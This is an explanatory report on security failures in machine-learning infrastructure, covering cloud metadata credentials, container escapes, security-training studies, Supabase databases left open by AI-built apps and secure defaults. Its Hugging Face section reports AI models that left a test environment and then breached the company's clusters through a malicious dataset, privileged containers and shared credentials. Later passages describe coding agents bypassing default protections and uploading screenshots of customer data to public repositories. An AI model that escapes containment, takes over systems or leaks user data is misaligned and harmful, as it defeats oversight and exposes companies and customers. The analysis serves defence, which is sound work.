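A notebook on a rented cloud machine may have access to other cloud resources even if the engineer never entered any credentials. Most cloud companies run a metadata service that gives programs on a machine information about it and temporary credentials for its role. The service is normally available to any program on the machine, so any code run in the notebook can use the role's permissions, including code in a malicious model file that the engineer opens.

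Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends keeping applications away from the metadata service, either with firewall rules or by enforcing version 2 of Amazon's service. Version 2 requires a program to obtain a session token and include it in its requests. This stops many attacks in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an address, because the outsider usually can't make the application complete both steps. But according to Expert Insights, LiteLLM lets administrators forward requests to any address with the headers that carry the token, which defeats the protection.

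Version 2 also does little against someone running ordinary code directly on the notebook machine, since that code can request a token too, so the role itself has to have narrow permissions. If several people share a notebook server, they can all use its role, and the cloud company's records may not show which of them did. Separate notebook machines with separate roles avoid both problems, but cost more and take longer to set up.

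### Containers, nodes and clusters

Companies that run many containers usually use a program such as Kubernetes to spread them across a cluster of machines, called nodes. A company that trains models for customers may run different customers' jobs on the same node, because graphics processors are too expensive to leave idle.

The containers on a node share the core of its operating system, which also keeps them apart. A container's settings can weaken this separation. A "privileged" container has most of the barriers removed, usually because it has to manage disks or hardware, and code inside it can often take control of the node. An intruder with full control of the node can read the files and memory of every job there, including other customers' data. In the experiment with the decoy MCP server, 4 of the 24 attackers tried to break out of its container.

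What the intruder can reach next depends on the node's permissions. A node needs some access to the rest of the cluster, for example to download programs and attach storage. If it can read only the secrets for its own jobs, the intruder gets only the data on that machine. Some permissions are more powerful than they sound. For example, an account that can create containers anywhere in the cluster may be able to start a privileged one on each node and take over every node.

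If each customer has separate nodes, or each job has its own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from one container can't directly reach another customer. This isolation leaves more processors idle. A reasonable compromise is to let jobs from the same customer share a node, but run code from strangers elsewhere. That code can include datasets, notebooks and loading scripts, which the security company Rapid7 notes may look like research materials but often behave like executable code.

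### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's workers, the programs that process files uploaded by strangers. They then took control of a node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that the intruders were OpenAI models that had left a test environment.

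The disclosure names two weaknesses in data processing. One involved datasets that come with their own loading code, and the other involved templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in. Some template languages can also call functions, so a template from a stranger can contain instructions. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) instead describes the first weakness as a way to read files. A dataset's settings could name files on the worker itself, and the site would return their contents, including the worker's secrets. In both accounts, the worker trusted settings that a stranger had written.

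Hugging Face followed the disclosure with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a later analysis, Kaspersky notes that the worker had no adequate isolation, although datasets are known to contain code. Another later analysis, trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, emphasises that the intruders needed hardly any more flaws after the first break-in, because almost every step used a valid credential or a permission that the system had already granted.

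| Area | What the intruders could use | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | A worker that ran strangers' code without a sandbox | An isolated worker that holds no lasting secrets |
| Node | A privileged container and the node's cloud credentials | An unprivileged container with no access to the metadata service |
| Cluster permissions | A role that could create containers anywhere in the cluster | Permission to create them only where the program needs them |
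| Stored credentials | One object that held 136 keys | Separate objects, each readable by one program |
| Several clusters | One administrator credential that they shared | A different, weaker credential for each cluster |
| Source code | A token that could change code | A token that can only read, where that is enough |

The shared administrator credential probably did the most damage. It belonged to an internal service that connected to several clusters, and it gave the intruders full control of two of them within one second. If each cluster had required its own credential, they would have had to find each one separately. They also obtained a key for Hugging Face's private network. A single-use key would have let them register only one device, but Kaspersky says they used this one to register 181 without causing an alert.

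Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published packages were clean. The intruders did reach some internal datasets, and on 16 July the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with discovering the intrusion. Kaspersky says Hugging Face's systems blocked repeated attempts over several days and its detection software recognised the attack, but neither got the staff's attention in time. The two accounts are compatible. Serious alerts at Hugging Face now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, a change that supports Kaspersky's point.

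The company also fixed the weaknesses in data processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened its admission controls, rules that can block containers with dangerous settings from starting. These changes address the entry point and probably the privileged containers. The disclosure doesn't mention splitting up the shared credentials or reducing what they permit, though the company may have done so since. Replacing a credential that opens several clusters locks out whoever stole it, but anyone who steals the replacement can get into the same clusters.

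SANS Internet Storm Center calls the techniques mundane and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials, advice it might also have given after a break-in by people. The number of attempts was more unusual. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and Kaspersky estimates that an agent can try five hundred routes where a person might try five. It also reports that the intruders had administrator rights within 13 hours. Attackers are now much more likely to find an unnecessary permission that was once fairly safe because nobody would bother to look for it.

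### Whether narrow permissions slow research

Researchers object that they can't list in advance what an experiment will need. Someone trying a new dataset on a Friday afternoon may find that the training job isn't allowed to read it. If the only administrator has gone home, the rented processors sit idle all weekend. After a few refusals, people borrow a colleague's key or ask for full access and keep it. The company is then worse off than if it had given them fairly broad access at the start.

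This is a real drawback, and none of the incident reports measures it. But most of the excessive permissions at Hugging Face belonged to programs. Kaspersky says excessive access is generally more common in the accounts of servers and applications than in those of people. A program that processes datasets does much the same thing every day, so an engineer can spend a few weeks recording which permissions it uses, then remove the others without delaying anyone's experiment. The main risk is breaking a task that runs only once or twice a year, so the engineer needs a quick way to restore a permission.

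People who run experiments need more freedom. A company can give it to them in a separate cloud account that has a spending limit, cleaned copies of the data and no connection to the systems that serve customers. Researchers can then start machines and install software without asking, and an intruder would find little beyond the experiments. This works less well when an experiment needs real customer data. For that, the company can grant access that expires after a day, preferably through a system that approves routine requests automatically and records them.

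Approval makes little sense at the furniture shop, where the one engineer would be approving their own requests. The five roles are still worth setting up because they restrict the programs rather than the engineer. The engineer can keep a separate administrator login for changing the roles and never use it on the notebook machine.

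## Whether lack of security training explains the failures

The furniture shop's engineer might give every program the same all-powerful role because nobody has ever explained the danger. The engineer might also understand the danger perfectly well and have a chatbot to finish by Friday. Ignorance is the usual explanation. After reviewing the literature, Appel, in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), concludes that the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on practitioners' awareness and education, and that both are generally low. The common argument for more training runs as follows:

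1. Many machine-learning engineers have had no security training.
2. Engineers without training write and configure software less securely.
3. Training them would therefore prevent much of the harm.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that engineers who know a setting is unsafe will avoid it, even when they are short of time and it is the one that works.

### What machine-learning engineers know

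For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues tested their questions on 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students, then ran a 25-question survey online. They described four attacks on models, including poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead a model, and asked participants whether they had heard of each one and whether they had taken precautions against it. Awareness was low overall. Appel notes that almost two-thirds of participants rated security as important or very important, yet 24 per cent had heard of none of the four attacks.

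Participants who had worked in machine learning for longer tended to know more, but those with higher degrees did not. Someone can earn a doctorate in machine learning without taking a security course, so this doesn't show that such courses are useless.

The clearest figure for how many practitioners lack security knowledge comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 people by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues. While 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, only 34.5 per cent reported knowledge of security. The share in the whole profession may be lower still, since about one in ten participants worked for an IT security organisation, and some people declined to take part because they felt they didn't know enough. The figures are self-assessments, though, and someone can take a security course and still not feel knowledgeable.

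For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. Some saw no connection between security and their own work, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

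All three groups of researchers asked mainly about attacks on models, which have little to do with passwords, ports and storage. Mink and colleagues deliberately left out threats that aren't unique to machine learning. Whether an engineer knows about poisoning, or about altered pictures that mislead a model, doesn't show whether they will set up a firewall correctly or keep training data out of a public folder.

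The little evidence recorded on ordinary security suggests that some engineers have had training in it. Several participants had taken general company courses on passwords, phishing and access to code and data, though one described the content as "very, very basic stuff". When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges, participants seemed more worried about access control and stolen computing power than about attacks on models. Practitioners may therefore be more alert to ordinary threats than their low awareness of model attacks suggests.

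These surveys and interviews are also dated, since they appeared between 2021 and 2023, before most of today's gateways, agents and model servers came into wide use.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report two newer studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but neither sample resembles a typical machine-learning team. They surveyed 12 professionals, nine of whom had worked in security, and recruited some of them at a conference for women in cybersecurity. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference, but 12 people are too few to show much about the profession.

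Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking exercises in which players earn a hidden piece of text by completing a task. In one, the students poisoned a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them thought machine learning and security were connected. But the call for participants asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and the researchers measured opinions rather than whether anyone wrote safer code.

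Developers outside machine learning often lack security training too. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024), in *Training Developers to Code Securely*, surveyed 962 developers of all kinds and found that most had received no secure-coding training. Gasiba and Lechner (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed more than 190 industrial software developers and concluded that industry needs to educate them about secure-coding guidelines. The complaint predates the current AI boom. Dark Reading's *Study* (2013) describes a security quiz taken by about 600 application developers, most of whom had less than three days of training. The average score was 59 per cent, and developers with more than seven years of experience did no better.

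Many machine-learning engineers probably do have little security training, then, but so do many of the people who build online shops and banking apps.

### Whether their code is less secure

If machine-learning engineers were unusually careless or ignorant, their code should contain more vulnerabilities than similar software. The closest comparisons measure general code quality, not vulnerabilities. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) cites a comparison of 59 deep-learning systems with 59 traditional ones that found no significant difference in ten common signs of poor design. Comparisons of notebooks with ordinary Python scripts have conflicting results. Notebooks broke more quality rules in a sample from GitHub, but scripts did worse in a sample from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions.

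Mignard and colleagues also checked 265,363 Kaggle notebooks and found that a user's expert rank for sharing code did not predict the quality of that code. The rank isn't a security qualification, but the result is a reason not to assume that experienced people write better code.

*On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined the security of code that notebook authors appeared to have copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The scanner Bandit checked 193,248 pieces of this code and produced 7,039 security warnings, about one for every 27 pieces. It rated 73 per cent of the warnings as low severity and only 66 warnings as high. Yang and colleagues concluded that harmful reuse was not a severe problem.

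| Warning | Number | Bandit's rating | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an `assert` statement | 1,705 | Low | When a security check depends on it |
| Import of pickle | 1,464 | Low | When the program loads a stranger's file |
| Ordinary random numbers | 1,130 | Low | When the program uses them to create a password or key |
| Opening a web address without restricting its type | 545 | Medium | When a stranger can choose the address |
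| Possible hard-coded password | 347 | Low | When the password is real and still works |

The severity ratings are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Imports of pickle and possible passwords make up about 35 per cent of the low-severity warnings, yet loading a malicious model file with pickle can give an attacker control of a machine, and one working key was enough to start the LiteLLM attack. A low rating is reasonable for a program that loads only its own files, but Bandit can't distinguish such programs from others.

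Copied code is also an unlikely source of secrets, because an answer on a public forum seldom contains a working key. The engineer adds the key later, in a line they write themselves.

Scanners like Bandit can find a call to a risky function, a hardcoded password, or a connection with its encryption checks turned off. But they can't find most of the mistakes that let strangers into AI systems, because those mistakes are in firewall rules, container settings, storage links and cloud account permissions. They also miss many errors in the code itself. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) reports that five scanners found almost none of 410 known flaws in four machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch.

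Searching for working credentials is a more direct test. In 2023, NVIDIA's AI Red Team searched about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks from Kaggle and found more than 140 different credentials that still worked, including some for OpenAI, Amazon and GitHub. That is roughly one for every 25,000 files, although many of the files were versions of the same project. The team also found over 45,000 places where common libraries loaded pickled files, but none where a program loaded a model or other saved object from a source that an attacker could easily hijack.

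NVIDIA acknowledges that competition code isn't representative of finished products, but its team found the same range of problems, including hard-coded credentials, in more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub. The team didn't search other kinds of software, so its results don't show whether machine-learning developers make these mistakes more often than other developers.

Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, found no security issues in notebooks themselves. They were mainly looking for ordinary bugs and examined 230 by hand, so they could easily have missed a leaked key. They did find vulnerabilities in the programs that run notebooks. Of 62 security-related changes to those programs, 17 concerned access control, including one that added missing authentication to some functions.

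The people who wrote those programs were building server software, not learning to code to analyse data. The same is true of the people who wrote the 12 open-source model-deployment tools covered in *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects*. The study examines 149 vulnerabilities in these tools, 68 of them critical or highly severe. An engineer who installs one of the tools also installs its flaws, and training that engineer will not remove them.

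### Whether training changes what people write

Ryan and colleagues looked for research that focused on whether training makes code more secure and found none. Studies that touched on the question have conflicting results, and one is internally inconsistent. Its text reports that developers' scores on a security task were "highly correlated" with having taken security classes, but its table gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that developers who had taken the classes did slightly worse.

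The best-known evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams wrote programs and then attacked each other's. Some participants had taken a related online security course. The organisers reported in 2016 that the course might have had quite a large effect, with a p-value of 0.086. If the course had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 9 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent.

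Two papers published in 2020 reported no significant effect of training in the same contest, and one concluded that training probably had a small impact at most. Ryan and colleagues object that narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance doesn't show that training fails, especially since some of the other participants may have taken security courses elsewhere. They are right, but the result doesn't show that training works either.

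In an experiment in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers used one of two analysis tools to repair five pieces of vulnerable code, then repeated ten coding tasks they had done earlier, without any tool. Those who had practised with the newer tool improved more. The experiment suggests that people can learn from good feedback on their mistakes. But it compared two tools rather than training with no training, and the tasks involved writing short functions, not configuring servers and storage.

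The largest claimed benefits come from a company that sells training. Secure Code Warrior's *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure-by-Design Upskilling Initiatives* reports that training reduced vulnerabilities by between 22 and 84 per cent, based on data from 26 per cent of the company's customers. Results varied most among smaller companies with few developers, as would be expected from chance, because a few vulnerabilities more or less change a small total by a large percentage. A company that starts paying for training may also start using scanners or reviewing code more carefully.

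In experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, described by Boenisch and colleagues, knowing about secure practices didn't guarantee that computer science students wrote secure programs. The students generally put working software ahead of security, and they used security measures significantly more often only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. In another experiment, each additional year of programming experience made a secure result about 5 per cent more likely, though security was low overall among both students and professionals.

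The effect of a course can also fade. Ryan and colleagues cite a study in which a team's interest in security gradually declined after a one-off consultancy and training event. At another company, developers had trouble applying formal training to their work at first, but security improved once they began discussing it every day. Annual compliance courses have a particularly bad reputation, and a participant in one study called them "a layer of Dante's Hell".

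A company with many machine-learning teams could test security training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them. Six months later, it could count the open servers, working keys in code and overly broad storage links in each half. Without a trial like this, any estimate of how much harm training would prevent is a guess.

### Other explanations for the failures

Ignorance best explains some mistakes. Some developers didn't realise that `trust_remote_code` runs a publisher's code, and a few minutes' explanation would have corrected them. Training is most likely to help in such cases, where an engineer has a real choice, misunderstands it, and can use the lesson the same day. Ryan and colleagues found that the literature consistently recommends training relevant to the developer's own work and easy to act on. The furniture shop's engineer would benefit more from an hour on bind addresses,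 storage links and revoking keys than from a course on attacks with altered images.

In other cases, developers weakened security deliberately. Jiang and colleagues found changes to Jupyter's software that relaxed security settings to make it easier to use. One change suppressed encryption warnings on single-user servers, because encryption is awkward to set up and many of these users aren't professionals. This may be sensible for a notebook on one person's machine, but it is dangerous on a public server. The developers knew the setting well enough to write an exception to it, so a lesson on encryption probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

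Ollama's official container command can expose the server, and users who copy it inherit that risk. Training might help an engineer notice the problem, but a safer command would protect everyone who copies it, including people who never take a course.

Code that was harmless in an experiment can also become dangerous in production. NVIDIA's team thinks that researchers care most about trying ideas quickly and don't see themselves as targets, because they usually aren't running a service for the public. On Kaggle this attitude is fairly reasonable, since the code runs on temporary machines isolated from the researcher's own. It is much less reasonable after someone copies the same notebook to a company network. Similarly, Jupyter's developers originally designed it for one person on one machine, but many organisations now run it in the cloud or on shared platforms.

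NVIDIA's team also points out that insecure habits persist despite public warnings and fairly convenient security tools. This suggests that a lack of information isn't the main problem, although many researchers may never have read the warnings.

Deadlines and unclear responsibilities affect even people who have read security guidance. Boenisch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers may neglect security and privacy entirely as a deadline approaches. Mink and colleagues heard about company pressure, security and machine-learning teams that seldom spoke to each other, and models that nobody was clearly responsible for defending. Their 21 interviews can't show how common these problems are. The interviews were about attacks on models, but the same gaps could easily leave nobody responsible for a storage folder or a key.

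The team that left LiteLLM's master key unrevoked, for example, already knew which keys it had to revoke, so it would have learned nothing new from a lesson on the dangers of leaked keys. Making one named person responsible for revoking them would probably have helped more.

Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA employ many security specialists, yet all three had projects with the ShadowMQ flaw, and Microsoft's researchers published a link that exposed 38 terabytes of private files. The people involved may still have had no security training. The researchers who created Microsoft's link may not have understood how much it exposed, even though colleagues could have told them. A course might have helped them, but so might a rule that the security team checks every storage link before it goes into a public repository.

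## Security of code written by AI tools

A security course for the furniture shop's engineer will prevent fewer mistakes if the engineer no longer writes the code. AI models now write much of the code at AI companies, often through coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write, run and correct code with little supervision. Whether this makes open databases and leaked data more common depends on who would otherwise have done the work. An agent may make fewer security mistakes than an engineer with no security training but more than a specialist. Agents may also build apps that nobody would otherwise have built, and any leaks from those apps add to the total.

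### How a missing rule opens a database

Suppose the shop wants a web page where customers can register returns. A coding agent can build one on Supabase, a service that supplies apps with a ready-made database. Each return is a row in a table, with the customer's name, address and reason for returning the item.

On many websites, the browser contacts a program on the company's server, and that program controls what is fetched from the database. A Supabase app can query the database directly from the browser, using a public key that any visitor can find in the page's code. The key only identifies the app and, unlike the shop's storage key, isn't secret. Supabase's *Aikido* describes limited access with it as expected. Rules inside the database, known as row-level security, determine which rows each visitor gets.

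| Row-level security on the returns table | What a customer can read | What a stranger can read |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Every return | Every return |
| On, with a rule that admits any logged-in user | Every return | Nothing, until they open an account |
| On, with a rule that matches each row to its customer | Their own returns | Nothing |
| On, with no rule | Nothing | Nothing |

The harmless mistake, in the last row, is easy to notice because the page stays empty. Leaving row-level security off is dangerous and easy to miss, because the returns page still works normally, requesting only the current customer's returns. A stranger with the same key can request every customer's returns. If the rules for writing are missing too, the stranger may also be able to change or delete them.

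An agent that stops once the page works will therefore leave the database open, as Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables that people create in its control panel, but Antipov adds that an agent may bypass this safeguard by creating tables with its own commands. People also find the rules difficult, and Supabase (2026) concedes that they "can be complex for developers new to the pattern".

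### The 16,326 open databases

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported finding 16,326 Supabase databases with tables that strangers could read. Its researchers identified about 300,000 websites that appeared to use Supabase and used each site's public key to check whether they could read a table that many apps have. They could have missed databases in which only less common tables were open.

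The researchers mostly looked at column names rather than contents, and concluded that 9,104 of the databases held personal data, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. They examined a few databases more closely to confirm that the problem affected real people. One, from a service for creators of adult content, had records of 65,467 users, including dates of birth and payment details, and more than 100,000 private messages. Another, from a company that helps people move to Canada, contained 884 passwords in readable form.

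*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard's researchers blame apps built by AI coding agents for the exposed data. The researchers chose websites that used Supabase, whether or not an AI had built them, so 16,326 isn't a count of AI-built apps. Many of them probably are AI-built, though, because AI agents create 60 per cent of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

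If agents and people left databases open equally often, agents would account for about 60 per cent of the new open ones. A larger share would be evidence that agents are worse. If it were 80 per cent, for example, a database created by an agent would be about 2.7 times as likely to be open as one created by a person:

(80 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.7

To do this calculation with real figures, researchers would have to know who created each database, which a website's code doesn't always reveal.

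### Scans of AI-built apps

Other researchers studied apps they knew an AI tool had built. Lovable is a service that turns a written description into a working app. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a study in which the Hamburg security company Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase, and 24,664 sites sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in.

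That isn't necessarily a fault, because some data, such as an online shop's product list, is meant to be public. The 7,403 sites that sent records containing email addresses are a better sign of trouble, although some of those were public contact addresses or test data. The serious cases included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and a forum with over 200,000 chat messages. Crissy Field sells security checks, and the archive isn't a representative sample of Lovable apps.

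The security company Symbiotic Security scanned apps built with Lovable and four other AI tools for *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026). It found at least one critical flaw in 173 apps, or 16 per cent. This figure is more useful than the 98 per cent in the title, because about half of the 6,185 findings were low-severity or informational.

| Scan | Sample | What counted | Result |
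|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | Strangers could read a table | 16,326 (5%) |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | Records with email addresses reached visitors without a login | 7,403 (21%) |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built apps that use Supabase | At least one critical flaw of any kind | 173 (16%) |

These percentages are not evidence that AI-built apps are three or four times as likely to leak as others, because UpGuard's sample also included AI-built apps and each team counted something different. For example, an email address on a contact page would count in the second row but might not indicate an open table of users.

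The scans are also weak evidence of how well the newest models write code. The archived Lovable pages date from December 2025 to September 2026, and AI companies released several new models in that time. A finished app also reflects its builder's requests and any later changes. Testing a model directly would require giving a named version the same task, such as the returns page, many times and counting how often it left the table open.

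The problem predates all of these models. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) covers missing or inadequate row-level security in apps that Lovable generated up to April 2025, with a severity score of 9.3. According to a social media post that Intruder reproduces, a researcher found 170 open databases among 1,645 Lovable apps that year, or about one in ten. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Anyscale similarly held Ray's operators responsible for isolating their clusters, but Lovable's argument is weaker because people can hardly take meaningful responsibility for row-level security if they have never heard of it. Ray's users were mostly engineers, while 80 per cent of the people who build apps with Lovable are non-technical, according to company figures reported in Stan's *Lovable* (2026).

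Supabase has since stopped making new tables available to apps automatically. Tables that were already open keep their old permissions until their owners change them.

### Screenshots in public repositories

A coding agent can also leak data without making a mistake in the code. In September 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies into public repositories. The screenshots showed customer records and unreleased features. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the leak "PixelLeak".

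An agent that changes a web page may take a screenshot to check that the page looks right, then upload it so that a reviewer can approve the change. If the agent was logged in to the company's real system, the screenshot may contain real customers' names and orders. The company could avoid this by giving the agent a test copy of the website with invented customers.

Secret scanners offer little protection here because most search text, and a screenshot is an image. It would work better to restrict the agent's token to writing only to the shop's private repository, so that the hosting site would refuse an upload anywhere else.

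The average was about 38 screenshots per company, so many of these companies probably leaked screenshots repeatedly. People also upload screenshots carelessly, and without a matching count for them, the figure can't show that agents do it more often. Agents may still pose a larger risk, because they can take and upload screenshots all day without anyone looking at them.

### Flaws that models find

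Models can also find mistakes in code that professional engineers maintain. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* describes a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's AI features. An organisation that uses Supabase can choose how much of its data these features may read. Each request to them named an organisation and a project separately. Supabase looked up the organisation's choice, then let the AI tools read the project's data without checking that the project belonged to that organisation.

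Someone in two organisations could therefore name the more permissive one in a request for the other's project, giving the AI tools access that the project's owner had refused. Only members of both organisations could do this, and Claude rated the flaw as medium severity. This kind of mistake is hard to spot because each half of the request is valid on its own. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BTRNT5A3 · supabase/supabase* describes another flaw that Claude found in the same codebase and includes the code change that fixed it.

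These discoveries don't show that Claude would have avoided the same errors when writing the code. Looking for flaws is a different task from making a feature work, and an agent may never look for them unless someone asks, much like the students in Naiakshina and colleagues' experiments. The furniture shop's engineer could ask a second agent to examine the returns app as a stranger would, and it might well notice the rule that the first agent left out.

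### What a proof about a library covers

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of mistakes in code, whereas a search for flaws can find mistakes but cannot show that there are none. An engineer states a property precisely, such as "this function never reads past the end of its memory", and writes a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

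On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the 20 person-years that experts spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. The comparison makes the progress look somewhat larger than it is, because the seL4 proof covered the program's full intended behaviour. One of the new proofs shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

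Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can make software safer. Ollama's 2026 memory leak was an error of this general kind. Trying to prove that the conversion code never reads past the end of its data would have failed, exposing the mistake before anyone could exploit it.

But a proof applies only to what its statement mentions. Suppose Claude proves that the library the shop uses to fetch files from cloud storage has no memory errors. If the engineer then makes the folder of chats public, the library will fetch the chats for a stranger without any error. A setting at the cloud company, not the library, controls who can read the folder, and the engineer can change that setting after the proof is finished.

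Verifying the cloud company's software wouldn't prevent leaks caused by misconfiguration, because the software is supposed to serve a public folder to everyone. The Microsoft storage link that exposed 38 terabytes of private files worked as designed. To rule out that leak, someone would have had to specify that no stranger can read the backups, then check the account's actual permissions against that rule after every change. A computer can do such checks, but a person or an AI agent first has to decide which files are private.

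### A specialist, a beginner or no app at all

Few of these findings compare an agent with a trained engineer. The fairest test would have both build the same app in the same time, then count the missing rules and leaked keys. Claude's discoveries in Supabase show that a model can catch something professionals missed, but they don't show whether it would make fewer mistakes than a professional when building an app. A specialist who knows the shop also knows things the agent may not, such as that the "notes" column sometimes contains card numbers.

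An agent may write more secure code than an untrained person would. People without much security knowledge were leaving Supabase data open before agents could build whole apps. A Supabase book author found an app that leaked all its clients' personal data. O'Reilly's *Avoiding Unwanted Data Manipulation and Undisclosed Exposures* attributes such leaks to people who combine pieces copied from Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT without understanding them. An agent may add a row-level access rule that the person didn't know to ask for. But if it doesn't, an untrained person is unlikely to notice, and the finished app looks as trustworthy as a specialist's.

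Beginners often use AI agents to build apps they wouldn't have built otherwise. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes employees with no engineering or security training who publish internal tools, often without their company's knowledge. The security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with vibe-coding services. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the services made new apps public by default. Zakir Durumeric, chief executive of Censys, told Axios that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI apps.

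AI can therefore reduce the risk in each app and still increase the number of leaks. Suppose that engineers working without AI would have built 1,000 apps and left 10 per cent of the databases open, while people using agents build 5,000 and leave only 4 per cent open:

1,000 × 0.10 = 100 open databases

5,000 × 0.04 = 200 open databases

These numbers are invented, but they show how one person could correctly conclude that AI helps by comparing the two groups app by app, while another could correctly conclude that it does harm by counting open databases. The growth in exposed AI servers is similarly hard to interpret.

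Data can be exposed even when no one builds an app. If the furniture shop had no returns page, its staff might record returns in a spreadsheet that anyone with the link can open, much as Scale AI did with its training documents. A database with one correct rule would be safer, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the rule.

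## Secure defaults, routine checks and legal duties

Software is secure by default when a new installation starts with its protections on and the user has to do something to remove them. A database that blocks access until someone grants it protects the furniture shop's returns even if the person who builds the page knows little about security. Operators and cloud companies can secure servers that a software maker leaves open, but they have to find each one first. A law works only by making some of these parties act, so its effect depends on which ones it obliges.

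### Programs that start locked and programs that start open

For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) scanned the IPv4 internet in June 2021 for 18 programs whose administration functions let any visitor take over the server or its data unless a login protects them. They found 4,221 open copies, spread very unevenly.

| Program | Secure by default? | Exposed copies | Open to anyone |
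|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | No | 893 | 73.6% |
| Hadoop (data processing) | No | 923 | 60.2% |
| Nomad (cluster management) | No | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Zeppelin (notebooks) | No | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Since 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Kubernetes | Yes | 706,235 | 0.1% |

The top of the table exaggerates the effect of defaults because the scan left out the port that Docker normally uses for protected connections, so operators who had secured Docker would rarely be counted. Zeppelin and Jupyter are a fairer comparison because both are notebook programs, and the difference between them is a little over twofold.

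### Jupyter's token

Jupyter's notebook server originally started without a login. Version 4.3, released in December 2016, began requiring a randomly generated token by default. According to Jupyter's changelog, most users would not have to enter the token, because the program passes it along when it opens the browser.

There seems to be no before-and-after count of open Jupyter servers. Karl and colleagues scanned once, more than four years after the change, and compared versions instead. Fewer than 5 per cent of the servers ran very old versions, yet these made up 80 per cent of the open ones. With 9,549 servers in total and 313 of them open, that means at most 477 old servers, about 250 of them open:

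250 ÷ 477 ≈ 52 per cent of the old servers

63 ÷ 9,072 ≈ 0.7 per cent of the others

The default probably doesn't explain all of this gap. Someone who leaves a server on a five-year-old version is likely to neglect its security in other ways too. Karl and colleagues also write that most of the open notebooks ran versions released slightly after the change, which do ask for a password. This is consistent with their other statement only if "very old" includes those versions, in which case many owners had switched the protection off.

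Karl and colleagues call changes of this kind "effective, but slow", which seems fair, because the old versions were still causing problems years later and a new default can't protect a server that nobody updates. Attacks also continued after the change. Jiang and colleagues date the first ransomware attack on Jupyter notebooks to 2022 and report that people blamed its success on misconfigured security settings.

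### MongoDB's local-only default

MongoDB's developers changed the bind address instead of adding a login. From version 2.6, the official packages for the main Linux families accepted only local connections by default, but according to MongoDB's documentation, other installation methods still lacked this default.

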